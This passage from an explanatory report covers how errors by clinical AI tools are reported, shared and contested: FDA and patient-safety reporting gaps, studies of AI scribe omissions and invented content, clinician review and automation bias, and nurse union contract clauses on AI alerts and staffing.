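| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The missing location is a particular problem for AI because a tool can work well at one hospital and badly at another. The categories were also unreliable. Two reports were classified as deaths, but both descriptions indicated that the device was not to blame. Another report, classified as an injury, involved a patient with chest pain whose heart scan analysis had been falsely reassuring. The company investigated and attributed the error to its analyst rather than the software.

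The number of reports does not show which products are dangerous. Two products, a machine that identifies microbes and a home blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the 943 reports. Their makers may have been diligent about reporting, and the database does not record how often people use each device. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found reports of adverse events for only 36 of about 690 AI devices. Some of the other 95% probably had failures that no one reported.

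Macquarie University's *AI enabled medical devices raise safety concerns* describes a study of 266 events, 82% of which involved trouble acquiring the data that the AI needed. Only 11% involved the device itself, including its algorithms. Algorithms may rarely fail, but the difference may also partly reflect what users notice, because a poor image is easier to spot than a wrong interpretation of a good one. Patients were harmed in 16% of the events, and 4% were near misses. Since near misses are usually more common than harm, many of them probably never reached the FDA.

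Better reporting forms would help a little. The Patient Safety Authority (2025), a Pennsylvania agency that collects the incident reports state law requires, has asked hospitals to include the contributing factors and the outcome when they report an AI event. Babic and colleagues go further and suggest that manufacturers of AI devices send the FDA an update every three months if the training data or conditions of use have changed, and test whether similar patients get similar results. These steps would catch problems that only show up across many patients, but they would also make the FDA depend on manufacturers to look for their own faults.

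### Secrecy about hospitals and about products

Confidentiality encourages hospitals to be frank, but other users of a faulty tool need to know which tool it is. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the identities of the patient, the provider and the person who reported the error. These protections are not meant to conceal the vendor, so a patient safety organization (PSO) can generally name a product once it has removed everything that could identify the hospital.

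If only three hospitals use a product, publishing its name almost identifies the reporter, and naming a tool that a hospital built itself identifies that hospital. A patient safety organization with only two reports about a product may also hesitate to accuse the vendor publicly. It is safer to publish a general lesson, such as a reminder to check AI summaries against the current medication list. That advice is useful, but a hospital trying to find out whether version 4.2 of its software has a bug needs the product name and version number.

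The FDA's database is public and names products, but its reports often have too little detail to establish what happened. Patient safety organizations (PSOs) may hold the detailed analysis, but outsiders cannot see it. ECRI's hazard reports could combine the strengths of both, because they describe a specific problem to everyone affected without revealing who first reported it. The Joint Commission's AI guidance recommends much the same approach.

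Public criticism was more effective in the best-documented case. Epic revised its sepsis model after the University of Michigan published the model's error rate, and a confidential report could not have put the same pressure on the company. But Michigan had academics who wanted to publish. A small hospital that would never publish its findings might still send a form to ECRI.

### The federal program that ended

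The United States nearly had a national system for reporting clinical AI errors confidentially. In October 2023, President Biden ordered the health department to set up an AI safety program with patient safety organizations. According to a notice from the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the program would create a common approach to identifying clinical errors caused by AI and write specifications for a central repository of incidents that harmed patients or others, including through discrimination. The department would then analyze the data and send recommendations to care providers.

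AHRQ scheduled a public online meeting about the program for November 15, 2024, with AI-related findings from the national safety databases on the agenda. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Health Care*. The repository does not appear to have opened.

The revocation removed the instruction, but the 2005 Act still lets the agency write standard forms and collect data from PSOs, so it could add questions about AI without a new law. Its capacity to do so is doubtful. In March 2025 the health department announced that it would merge the agency into a new office, and Becker's Hospital Review's *AHRQ merger raises questions about future of safety, quality work* reports that industry leaders questioned how its safety work would continue. *Trump Has Quietly Throttled an Agency* (Allen, 2026) found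 that the agency had issued no new grants in over a year. Congress had given it $345 million for the 2026 fiscal year, but it had spent less than $15 million on grants. Grants are separate from the PSO program, but an agency in this condition is unlikely to start a national AI registry.

ECRI's network now does part of what the order was meant to do. Unlike a federal repository, it depends on one nonprofit's budget, and reporting to it is voluntary.

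### Legal protection for those who share

Hospitals and doctors have reason to worry about liability when AI contributes to an error, because it is often unclear who should pay. In October 2026 the American Medical Association proposed a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) notes that the framework targets indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts, which can oblige a customer to cover the vendor's legal costs. A hospital that has signed such a clause may have to pay for the vendor's mistakes as well as its own, which gives it another reason to keep quiet about errors.

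The legal protection that Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider could be a "safe harbor", a rule that shields a hospital from some legal consequences when it shares information. The 2005 Act already protects what a hospital sends to a PSO. A new safe harbor would help most where that protection is weak or absent, such as when an informatics team emails its counterparts at another hospital or warns a user group about a bug.

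Legal protection for these warnings might deprive an injured patient of evidence that the hospital knew its tool was faulty. A narrow rule could reduce that risk by protecting the warning itself but leaving medical records and test results open to the patient's lawyers, much as the 2005 Act does for records. The rule could also cover only warnings that name the product and version, so that hospitals would have to share information others can use to get the protection.

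Even a well-written safe harbor would probably have a modest effect. In the Inspector General's study, hospitals most often missed events because staff did not think of them as harm, which fear of lawsuits does not explain. Hospitals can already report to PSOs under legal privilege, yet they volunteered only seven of 79 recorded events to outside groups. Joyce and colleagues also propose using Medicare's quality measures to reward hospitals that build systems for finding and investigating AI errors, which might achieve more because hospitals have to find errors before they can share them.

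## Colleagues spread AI scribes and chatbots, and catch some of their errors

Clinicians often learn about AI scribes and chatbots from each other, and the colleague who recommends a tool may also warn about its mistakes. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists tell their peers that Epic's scribe cut documentation time by about 30% per visit at their clinic and let them look at the patient instead of the keyboard. They also report that it replaced pantoprazole, a stomach drug, with the Dutch word for plant care, and nebivolol, a heart drug, with a statement that the patient "reports no fun". Another draft advised a heart patient to continue chemotherapy.

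### Learning from colleagues

*Artificial intelligence in psychiatric care and education* (Poremski, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 nurses, psychiatrists and other staff at Singapore's Institute of Mental Health between May and July 2025. Staff often trusted colleagues who had tried a tool more than they trusted official messages. Staff also shared prompts, examples and "dos and don'ts". One psychiatrist said that technical experts could give an overview, but a peer could sit down with you and show you how to use the tool in clinic.

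The Singapore government had built tools that could handle some patient data, but most interviewees mentioned using commercial products such as ChatGPT because they worked better. Poremski and colleagues don't say whether the hospital had approved this use. Staff also had to improvise rules. When patients asked to run their own scribes during a session, one nurse had no rules to follow and refused based on clinical judgment.

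These interviews are good evidence of how staff choose tools, but not of how well colleagues catch errors. The participants came from one hospital and were all interested in AI. They also relied heavily on personal experience, which can lead people to trust a tool too much or too little. One occupational therapist thought a single good experience could win a colleague over, while a psychologist was still annoyed about one failed data analysis.

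Some clinicians use AI tools their employer has not approved. Wolters Kluwer, which sells clinical reference software, surveyed more than 500 American healthcare workers and published the results in January 2026. More than 40% knew of colleagues who used unapproved AI, and nearly 20% had used it themselves. The company benefits if hospitals buy approved products instead, but the figures are plausible. An informatics team can't test a tool it doesn't know about, and a clinician who used one without permission has a good reason not to report its errors.

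### Chatbots for physicians

OpenEvidence is a chatbot that answers clinical questions and cites medical literature. Advertising pays for it, and it is free for verified American clinicians, so a doctor can start using it on a colleague's recommendation without waiting for the hospital to buy it. The company said in 2025 that more than 40% of US physicians used it daily, but outsiders cannot easily check that figure.

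ECRI named chatbot misuse the top technology hazard for 2026. But according to the Betsy Lehman Center's *AI chatbots top ECRI's list of health technology hazards for 2026*, ECRI deliberately tested only widely available chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. It left out OpenEvidence, so its warning is not evidence that OpenEvidence is unsafe.

There is little independent evidence that OpenEvidence is accurate, either. In a small 2025 study, Mayo Clinic researchers tested it on five primary care cases. Physicians rated its answers highly, but the answers mostly supported what they already planned to do. As with Watson for Oncology, agreement with doctors is weak evidence of accuracy. Doctors can check OpenEvidence's answers against the papers it cites, if they have time to read them.

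### What scribes get wrong

The University of California, Davis, asked doctors to check a scribe's drafts during a two-month pilot in 2024. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report that 31 volunteer physicians used it for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them. They looked for three main kinds of error:

| Error | Share of drafts | Example |
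|---|---|---|
| Omission | 18% | A CT scan the doctor had discussed was missing |
| Invented content | 11.5% | The note included advice on substance abuse that the doctor never gave |
| Misattributed or accidentally included content | 9.3% | The note listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's |

Doctors judged that 19 of the rated drafts (5.3%) contained an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. If the rated drafts were typical, the pilot produced about 400 such drafts. Yet a doctor who tries the scribe on ten visits has about a 58% chance of seeing no serious error, and may then recommend it to colleagues in good faith.

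The doctors rated their own patients' notes, typically about four hours after the visit, so they may have forgotten some of what the notes left out. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing notes with transcripts. Fox works at Composo, a company that evaluates AI software. The team ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes, which produced 565 notes. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other AI reviewers then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this review in 31.3% of notes.

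Some of these errors could change a patient's care. One scribe replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug, in a patient's medication list. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed that note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the products described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

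None of the scribes had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. In one note, a scribe gave a patient whose name was inaudible the name "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%.

The measured error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Fox and colleagues had AI reviewers reassess the suspected errors in 115 notes. Under a strict standard, 28% of the notes had an error. Under a looser standard, which counted anything a reasonable person would want corrected, 97% did. Physicians checked samples of the errors that survived strict review and confirmed 32 of 33. A hospital cannot compare two vendors' error rates unless it knows how each vendor counted.

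Clinicians also write inaccurate notes. In a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used AI to check 98 clinician-written notes against the consultation transcripts. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, most often a missing fact. An AI scribe could therefore make many errors and still write notes no worse than a clinician's.

### What trials found

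*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) describes the largest randomized trial of scribes covered here, which ran at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), from November 2024 to January 2025. Researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians to one of two scribes, Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla, or to their usual way of writing notes. Doctors with a scribe used it in about a third of visits. Nabla reduced time spent on notes by 9.5% compared with doctors without a scribe, while DAX made no clear difference.

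Doctors said both scribes "occasionally" made clinically significant errors, with average scores of 2.7 for DAX and 2.8 for Nabla on a five-point scale. The most common errors were omissions and wrong pronouns, according to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*. There was one mild safety event. The survey scores leave out any omissions that doctors overlooked.

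A smaller trial at the University of Wisconsin had more encouraging results on note quality. UW Health's *New research shows ambient AI measurably improves health care practitioner well-being* reports that researchers introduced a scribe to 66 clinicians in three randomized waves. According to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*, clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day (0.36 hours) on documentation, with no loss of note quality. Quality scores ranged from 3.97 to 4.99 out of 5, and the researchers saw no drift. UW Health has shared its playbook for introducing scribes with other health systems, which can copy its checks as well as the product.

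Veterans Health Administration researchers had 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians write notes from recordings of five primary care visits. Thirty raters, who did not know whether a person or an AI had written each note, scored the human notes higher in all five cases, according to RT Magazine's *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes*. The gap was widest for a patient with back pain recorded in a noisy room, where the clinicians' notes averaged 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3 (EMJ's *Doctors Make Better Clinical Notes than AI Scribes*).

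The clinicians in that study could concentrate on the recording, but a doctor in clinic also has to examine the patient and decide what to do. The rating scale may also be unreliable. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 study of emergency department notes in which two raters' scores on the original version of the scale were almost unrelated.

### Does review before signing work?

The usual answer to these errors is that a clinician should review each draft before signing it, and doctors tend to agree. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians at one medical group considered their scribe safe as long as somebody examined every note.

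Careful review can remove most serious errors. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in healthcare, cites research on notes that doctors dictated to older speech recognition software. Clinically significant errors appeared in 63.6% of the raw notes but 7.8% of the signed ones. However, professional transcriptionists had corrected those notes before the doctors saw them, whereas the doctor is usually the only person who reviews an AI scribe's notes.

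Reviewers working alone miss many errors, especially omissions. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a preliminary study of 75 reviews in which clinicians checked AI summaries of medical documents. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions with the original text beside them. When software highlighted material that the summary had probably left out, they found 60.3% and took no longer. Doctors checking an AI scribe's draft may do worse, because they usually rely on their memory of the conversation.

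Invented content is easier to catch because it is on the page. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes a test in which six physicians used AI drafts to write discharge notes. One of the 50 drafts listed a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five physicians deleted this, but the least experienced one left it in. One case is not enough to estimate how often doctors miss such errors, but it shows that a signed note can still be wrong.

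The researchers also found omissions in six drafts and compared them with the notes the same six physicians had written by hand for those patients. In 21 of those 36 notes, the physicians had left out the same item as the draft. Many omissions are therefore judgments about what belongs in a note, and counting them all as errors would exaggerate the danger.

A reviewer may also accept a wrong answer because it came from a computer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. They believed an AI had suggested a rating for each. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

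| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This was a laboratory test on images, so the figures don't apply directly to notes. But doctors have more reason to relax with a scribe than with this simulated AI, because most of a scribe's drafts contain no serious error. The federal agency AHRQ warns that people monitor automation less closely when it rarely fails.

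In the UC Davis pilot, 960 notes had editing data, and doctors signed 14.9% of them without changing a word. Bala (2026) cites this figure in a commentary on the temptation to stop checking. It is weak evidence of carelessness, because the doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated, so some unedited notes probably needed no editing. To find out whether the doctors missed errors, researchers would have to compare signed notes with recordings. Fox and colleagues say the obvious next step is to study what reviewers catch.

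AI can't yet take over the checking. In the companion paper, Fox and colleagues gave AI checkers pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. The checkers gave the flawed note a lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission, where guessing would get 50%. A better method listed the facts in the transcript, then looked for each one in the note. It detected 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete ones.

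An error that a reviewer misses in a patient's note can spread to later summaries. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers planted unsupported diagnoses in patients' notes and had AI summarize the records. A clinician reviewed a sample and judged 14 of the planted diagnoses clearly unsupported. Seven of these reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample is tiny, but hospitals increasingly use AI to both write and summarize notes.

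### Whisper's invented sentences

Some scribes first convert speech to text and then write the note from the transcript, so an error in the transcript can end up in the note. OpenAI's Whisper is a speech recognition model that other companies can build into their products. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Allison Koenecke and colleagues ran it on thousands of short recordings of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. The researchers considered 38% of these made-up passages harmful, for instance because they described violence. Made-up passages were more common for speakers with aphasia, who tend to pause longer.

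In October 2024, the Associated Press reported that hospitals were already using products built on Whisper. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems used Nabla, the best known of these products. OpenAI had advised against using Whisper in "high-risk domains". OpenAI told the news agency that it was working to reduce hallucinations and used researchers' findings when updating its models. Nabla said it knew about the problem and was addressing it. It had adapted Whisper to medical language and required clinicians to check and approve the notes.

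These replies are reasonable, but Nabla also deleted the original audio, which it said was for data safety, so a doctor who doubted a sentence in the draft could not check it against the recording. Koenecke's team could identify the invented text only because it had the audio, and could trace it to Whisper because it had run the model itself.

The study did not test Nabla or use recordings of medical visits, so the 1% figure may not apply to either. UCLA began its trial of Nabla nine days after the news report, and doctors there noticed errors about as often with Nabla as with DAX. The report reached far more people than a conference paper would have, but there is no public sign that hospitals stopped using Nabla because of it.

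### Med-Gemini's nonexistent body part

In 2024, Google published a paper on Med-Gemini, a family of AI models for medicine. The paper included an example report on a head CT scan that mentioned an old stroke in the "left basilar ganglia", a structure that doesn't exist. The basal ganglia are groups of nerve cells deep in the brain that help control movement, and the basilar artery supplies the brainstem. The model had apparently merged the two names, and the researchers and reviewers had missed the error.

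Bryan Moore, a neurologist who also works on AI, publicized the mistake in 2025. Google changed "basilar" to "basal" in its blog post about the research without announcing the correction. After Moore pointed out the unannounced edit on LinkedIn, Google restored the original wording and added an explanation. It said that "basilar" was a common transcription error that the model had learned from its training data, and that the report's meaning had not changed. The Verge covered the dispute in August 2025, when the paper still contained the error.

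Google is probably right that most neurologists would know what the report meant, but a less specialized reader might think of the basilar artery, where a stroke is a different condition. Med-Gemini was a research model that hospitals were not using for patient care, so this was not a near miss. The error is better evidence about reviewers, because many people had time to read a short example closely and still overlooked a visible mistake.

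### Why omissions rarely become news

Moore could prove his point without a medical record because anyone can look up the basal ganglia. The Dutch plant care error is just as easy to share because it is funny, fits in a screenshot, and reveals nothing about the patient. An omission is harder to prove. To show that a scribe left out a patient's weight loss, a doctor would need both the note and a record of the conversation. The conversation is confidential, and the vendor may have deleted the recording. Colleagues might also argue that the detail did not belong in the note.

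Social media therefore misleads clinicians about which errors to look for. Omissions were the most common error in both the UC Davis pilot and the UCLA trial, but a doctor who knows scribes mainly from colleagues' jokes will look for absurd words. *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Writing* similarly suggests that better AI may make fewer obvious mistakes in journal articles, leaving subtle ones to accumulate. If scribes improve in the same way, clinicians will have fewer errors to post about even if serious omissions remain.

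Patients can catch some errors that look plausible and that doctors miss, because they know their own history and can often read their notes online. KevinMD's *The hidden risks of AI documentation tools in clinical practice* (2026) describes a patient who found an incorrect entry that her physician had missed before finalizing the chart. MDLinx's *'Please, please proofread your AI notes'* (2026) reports on a physician assistant who found scribe errors as a patient and asked colleagues on Reddit to check their notes more carefully. Such a post may well make readers more careful, but a hospital can't use it to check its own scribe unless the post names the product and describes the fault.

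### NHS England's warning

NHS England, which sets rules for NHS organizations, published guidance on AI scribes in April 2025, after clinicians had already adopted them widely. That June, its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned NHS organizations that products that did not meet its standards were still in wide use and put patient safety and data protection at risk.

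In early 2026 NHS England published a register of scribe suppliers that had certified their own compliance. A clinic can easily use it to rule out some products, but it isn't an independent check on the suppliers. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England's 2026 guidance requires organizations that adopt a scribe to obtain the supplier's error rate and to keep auditing their own notes.

Regulators have made the clinician's review more important. In 2026 the UK's device regulator took the position that a scribe that summarizes consultations is not a medical device if a clinician reviews the summary, although NHS England had said in 2025 that it probably was. Participants at one of the regulator's workshops worried that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable. They also noted that these products have no established standard of measurement, so an NHS organization that asks a supplier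 for its error rate needs to ask how the supplier counted errors.

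## Nurses contest hospital algorithms

A nurse who thinks an AI alert is wrong may have to follow the hospital's protocol anyway or find a doctor who agrees to skip it, whereas a doctor who dislikes an AI scribe's draft can rewrite it. But many American nurses belong to unions, which, unlike registries and specialty societies, can negotiate contracts that bind the hospital. Several unions have won clauses on AI since 2024. The only formal dispute reported so far under those clauses is about layoffs rather than a wrong alert.

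### Who answers the alert

Hospitals often send AI warnings to nurses first. *Does AI-Driven Tool Improve Evidence-Based Care and Reduce Sepsis Mortality?* describes an emergency department where software tracks more than 150 facts about each patient and alerts the nurse, not the physician, when the risk of sepsis looks high. At Duke University Hospital, rapid response nurses received alerts from a tool called Sepsis Watch and passed them on to doctors. Some doctors were suspicious and asked why the tool had flagged a patient. Dina Sarro, who co-led those nurses, admits in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that she "wouldn't have a good answer".

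Nurses also notice things that the health record leaves out, such as how a patient's skin looks or how he answers a question. Their unease is useful evidence about a patient, even if they can't fully explain it. Columbia University researchers built a warning system, Concern, that tracks how often nurses check on a patient and whether they write notes such as "seems off". According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, early results showed that it warned of deterioration 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods.

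Software may also influence how many nurses work a shift. Many hospitals calculate each patient's *acuity*, a measure of how ill the patient is, and use it to predict how many hours of nursing the ward will need. If the scores are too low, the nurses on duty have too much to do.

### Two disputed sepsis alerts

Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, received an alert that a patient with leukemia had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm did not take the leukemia into account. By her account, hospital rules required her to follow the sepsis protocol, she needed a doctor's approval to override it, and she could face discipline if she was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this exposed him to infection and extra cost, and the test was negative. Becker's Hospital Review summarizes the story from a June 2023 Wall Street Journal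 article, and Healthcare Brew (2024) identifies the tool as Epic's sepsis model.

UC Davis described its rules differently. It said that it recommends the blood test but does not require it, that a nurse who disagrees should use her judgment and contact the physician, and that it disciplines nurses for overriding an algorithm only if they blatantly violate standards of care. Both accounts may be honest, since a policy can allow for judgment while nurses on the ward believe it doesn't and act on that belief.

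Beebe's explanation is plausible, since leukemia changes white blood cell counts and researchers later found that the Epic model did worse at hospitals with more cancer patients. But leukemia also weakens the immune system, which makes a blood test a sensible precaution. One negative test is weak evidence that nurses judge better than the model. In the Michigan study, 12% of the model's alerts were correct, so a nurse there who dismissed every alert would have been right 88% of the time but would have missed every case the model caught. To compare nurses with the model fairly, a hospital would have to record the nurse's opinion at each alert, before anyone knew the result.

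Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, refused to give a patient intravenous fluids after the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the elderly woman had arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the charge nurse told Hart to start the fluids, as the protocol required. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone and warned that her failing kidneys could not clear the fluid, which might end up in her lungs. A doctor overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

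The alert may have been correct, because the woman could have had sepsis. The danger came from the protocol attached to it, and a study of the model's accuracy would not have found that problem. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment. The incident happened a few years before the article, but the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, did not list it until 2026 (*Incident 1374*), so other hospitals had little chance of learning from it sooner.

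Permission to override an alert won't help nurses who don't doubt it. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at a Michigan trauma center, told the Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations.

### What the union survey can show

National Nurses United (NNU), the largest US union of registered nurses, surveyed its members between January 18 and March 4, 2024. More than 2,300 replied, or about 1% of the membership. National Nurses United published these results:

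| Answer | Nurses it applies to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Do not trust their employer to put patient safety first when it introduces AI | All respondents | 60% |
| Their assessments don't match the computer's acuity scores | The half whose employers use such scores | 69% |
| Automated handoff reports don't match their assessments | The 12% or so who get such reports | 48% |
| Cannot change AI assessments of, for example, pain or wounds | Those whose facilities use such devices | 29% |
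| Cannot modify scores that predict outcomes or complications | Those whose facilities use such scores | 40% |

A handoff is the information one nurse gives the next when transferring a patient's care. Breslin, who is also an NNU vice president, said automated versions had left out that a patient had COVID-19 or a severely weakened immune system. The 48% figure represents only about 130 people, or 6% of the sample. Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts* omits this qualification.

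The union published the survey with a call for an immediate pause on new AI in healthcare, and members who had trouble with AI were probably more likely to reply. Roughly 800 nurses reported a mismatch with acuity scores, which is good evidence that the conflicts exist. The results don't show how common the conflicts are among American nurses, or whether the nurse or the software was right.

The last row of the table is also less alarming than it looks, because a hospital could not test a risk model afterward if staff had edited its calculated scores. Whether a nurse may act against the score matters more. In an earlier NNU survey of 1,042 nurses, 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they thought were not in patients' best interests. Of those, 31% were not allowed to override it and another 34% needed permission. These two groups made up about 16% of all respondents.

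A larger survey of 7,200 nurses, by the consultancy McKinsey and the American Nurses Foundation, found more positive views. The nurses were generally optimistic about AI but worried about the quality of care and wanted more say in how hospitals use it. McKinsey advises companies on adopting AI, so its interests are opposed to the union's. None of these surveys compared nurses' judgments with patient outcomes, and an independent study that did so would be more useful than another opinion poll.

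### Where safety and staffing overlap

One way to tell a safety objection from a dispute about jobs is to ask whether proof that the tool is accurate would settle it. Such proof would settle Beebe's objection. The Minnesota Nurses Association (2025) told state legislators that it was also worried about job security, privacy, heavier workloads and the use of AI to retaliate against staff, and an accurate tool could still raise all of these concerns.

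Some complaints are partly about both accuracy and staffing. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in Modesto, California, estimates that half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. That would be a far lower false-alarm rate than the Epic model had at Michigan. But hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know are at high risk. With more nurses on duty, the same false alarms would do less harm. Kaiser said it tests and monitors its systems rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

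Acuity scores link safety and staffing most closely. Suppose a ward has 24 patients who each need eight hours of nursing a day, for a total of 192 hours, or 16 twelve-hour shifts. If the software underestimates those hours by 10%, the hospital schedules between 14 and 15 shifts. The nurses fall behind on their charting, so the software calculates the next scores without the latest signs of trouble and may set them even lower. Cathy Kennedy, a Kaiser nurse and NNU vice president at the time of the 2024 survey, called this a "vicious cycle".

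Nurses have less reason to complain about a workload score that is too high, since it brings them more help. Their reports will therefore reveal underestimates better than overestimates. UCLA Health's *Nurses' feedback drives evolution of workload acuity tool* describes a yearly check in which nurses rank their patients from most to least difficult and the hospital compares their views with the software's scores. The hospital has collected 15,000 surveys since 2021. Ranking helps reveal overestimates because a nurse who wants more staff can't rank every patient as the hardest. But it can't reveal scores that are too low for every patient, so the hospital also has to ask about the total workload.

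### From professional norm to contract term

In 2024, National Nurses United published a "bill of rights" that included a right to override AI within a nurse's scope of practice. On its own, the document had no more legal force than a specialty society's guideline. But a hospital with unionized nurses generally has to bargain with them over working conditions, and the nurses may be able to strike if the talks fail. Once the hospital signs a contract, a nurse who thinks the hospital has broken it can file a formal complaint called a *grievance*. If the two sides can't settle the grievance, an arbitrator may decide it, and a court can enforce the decision.

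That process has cost at least one hospital money, though not over AI. Human Resources Director's *Court affirms $275,000 nurse understaffing award against New York-Presbyterian* (2026) reports on the July 2026 ruling. The process can also be slow, since the hospital has fought several such awards in court.

These are some of the AI terms from 2025 and 2026:

| Employer | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|
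| Kaiser Permanente | August 2025 | AI shall "complement clinical judgment and professional practice". A joint task force discusses new technology and makes recommendations. |
| University of California | November 2025 | Nurses play a "central role in selecting, designing, and validating new technology". |
| NewYork-Presbyterian | February 2026 | A nurse who disagrees with AI may use clinical judgment. If AI "directly causes a diminishment in the current levels of employees", the two sides "will meet and discuss, in good faith, methods to avoid such impacts". |
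| Montefiore | February 2026 | The hospital may not require AI that overrides reasonable clinical decisions. It must meet the union if AI "causes a diminishment" in staffing or undermines care. |

The University of California wording is a summary by the union, National Nurses United, in *UC nurses ratify new four-year contract*. The NewYork-Presbyterian text comes from Schreiber (2026), *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses' strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, published on a socialist website that criticizes the New York State Nurses Association (NYSNA) for giving in too easily. Schreiber fairly objects that the clause on job losses promises only discussions. The clause on clinical judgment is more useful because it settles in advance the question Beebe and UC Davis disagreed on.

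Unions' summaries can make a deal sound stronger than it is. NNU told Healthcare Brew that a 2024 contract at Mission Hospital in North Carolina, which HCA owns, barred AI without union approval. But Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* quotes the union as saying only that nurses would "have a say" under new contracts at 17 HCA hospitals, which is much weaker than a veto.

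The Kaiser agreement covers a group of unions with about 62,000 members, including nurses. *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (Kochan, Kelly and Minster, 2026) describes more than 150 hours of talks in which the hardest question was when workers should get involved. The unions wanted to take part from the moment managers defined a problem. Management raised concerns about confidentiality and pointed out that decisions about technology were spread across the organization. Under the final text, employee input "may include" identifying problems, and the task force of five union and five management members cannot block a product. Kochan was not a wholly detached observer, because he had presented a plan for worker involvement to both sides before the talks.

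Contract clauses on AI can spread from one hospital to another. Pat Kane, NYSNA's executive director, wrote in 2025 that nurses at Northwell's South Shore University Hospital had won the right to review AI before the hospital introduced it, a first for New York State. Kane expected AI to come up in the New York City talks, and it did. Goldstein (2026), in *AGH nurses celebrate after approving three-year contract with staffing, salary increases*, reports that Allegheny General Hospital in Pittsburgh reached its first AI agreement that October. These agreements do not directly benefit nurses without a union.

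### Testing the clauses

UC Davis nurses used an older contract right in 2023, when the hospital introduced BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe, who is also a union representative, requested a formal meeting before the rollout. The nurses asked whether the sensor worked on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to alerts. Managers had few clear answers, according to Beebe, but said the sensor could help detect strokes caused by bleeding. She objected that such strokes affect a patient's speech and alertness well before they affect the vital signs BioButton measures.

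The hospital dropped the sensor after piloting it for about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring. The nurses were right to be skeptical, but the hospital seems to have based its decision on the pilot, and there is no sign that the meeting led to it.

The first known test of the newer clauses is under way at Montefiore, in the Bronx. Its nurses returned in February 2026 from a 41-day strike. On May 28 the hospital told 12 of them that it would eliminate their jobs in utilization review, which involves showing insurers that a patient's care is medically necessary. A contractor, Datavant, was to take over the work. Hughes (2026), in *Bronx Hospital Laid Off 12 Nurses to Replace Them With Outsourced AI*, reports that the nurses filed a grievance because Montefiore had not met with them first. They have since filed another because they suspect managers are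 doing some of the work.

Montefiore told the Bronx Times that the software was a "nonclinical program that helps facilitate the paperwork process". Its executives also say they don't know exactly which technology Datavant uses, so the AI clause may not apply. Neither grievance had produced a reported ruling by December 8, according to The Rupture Brief's *Montefiore Nurses File a Second Grievance Over Jobs Sent to Datavant* (2026).

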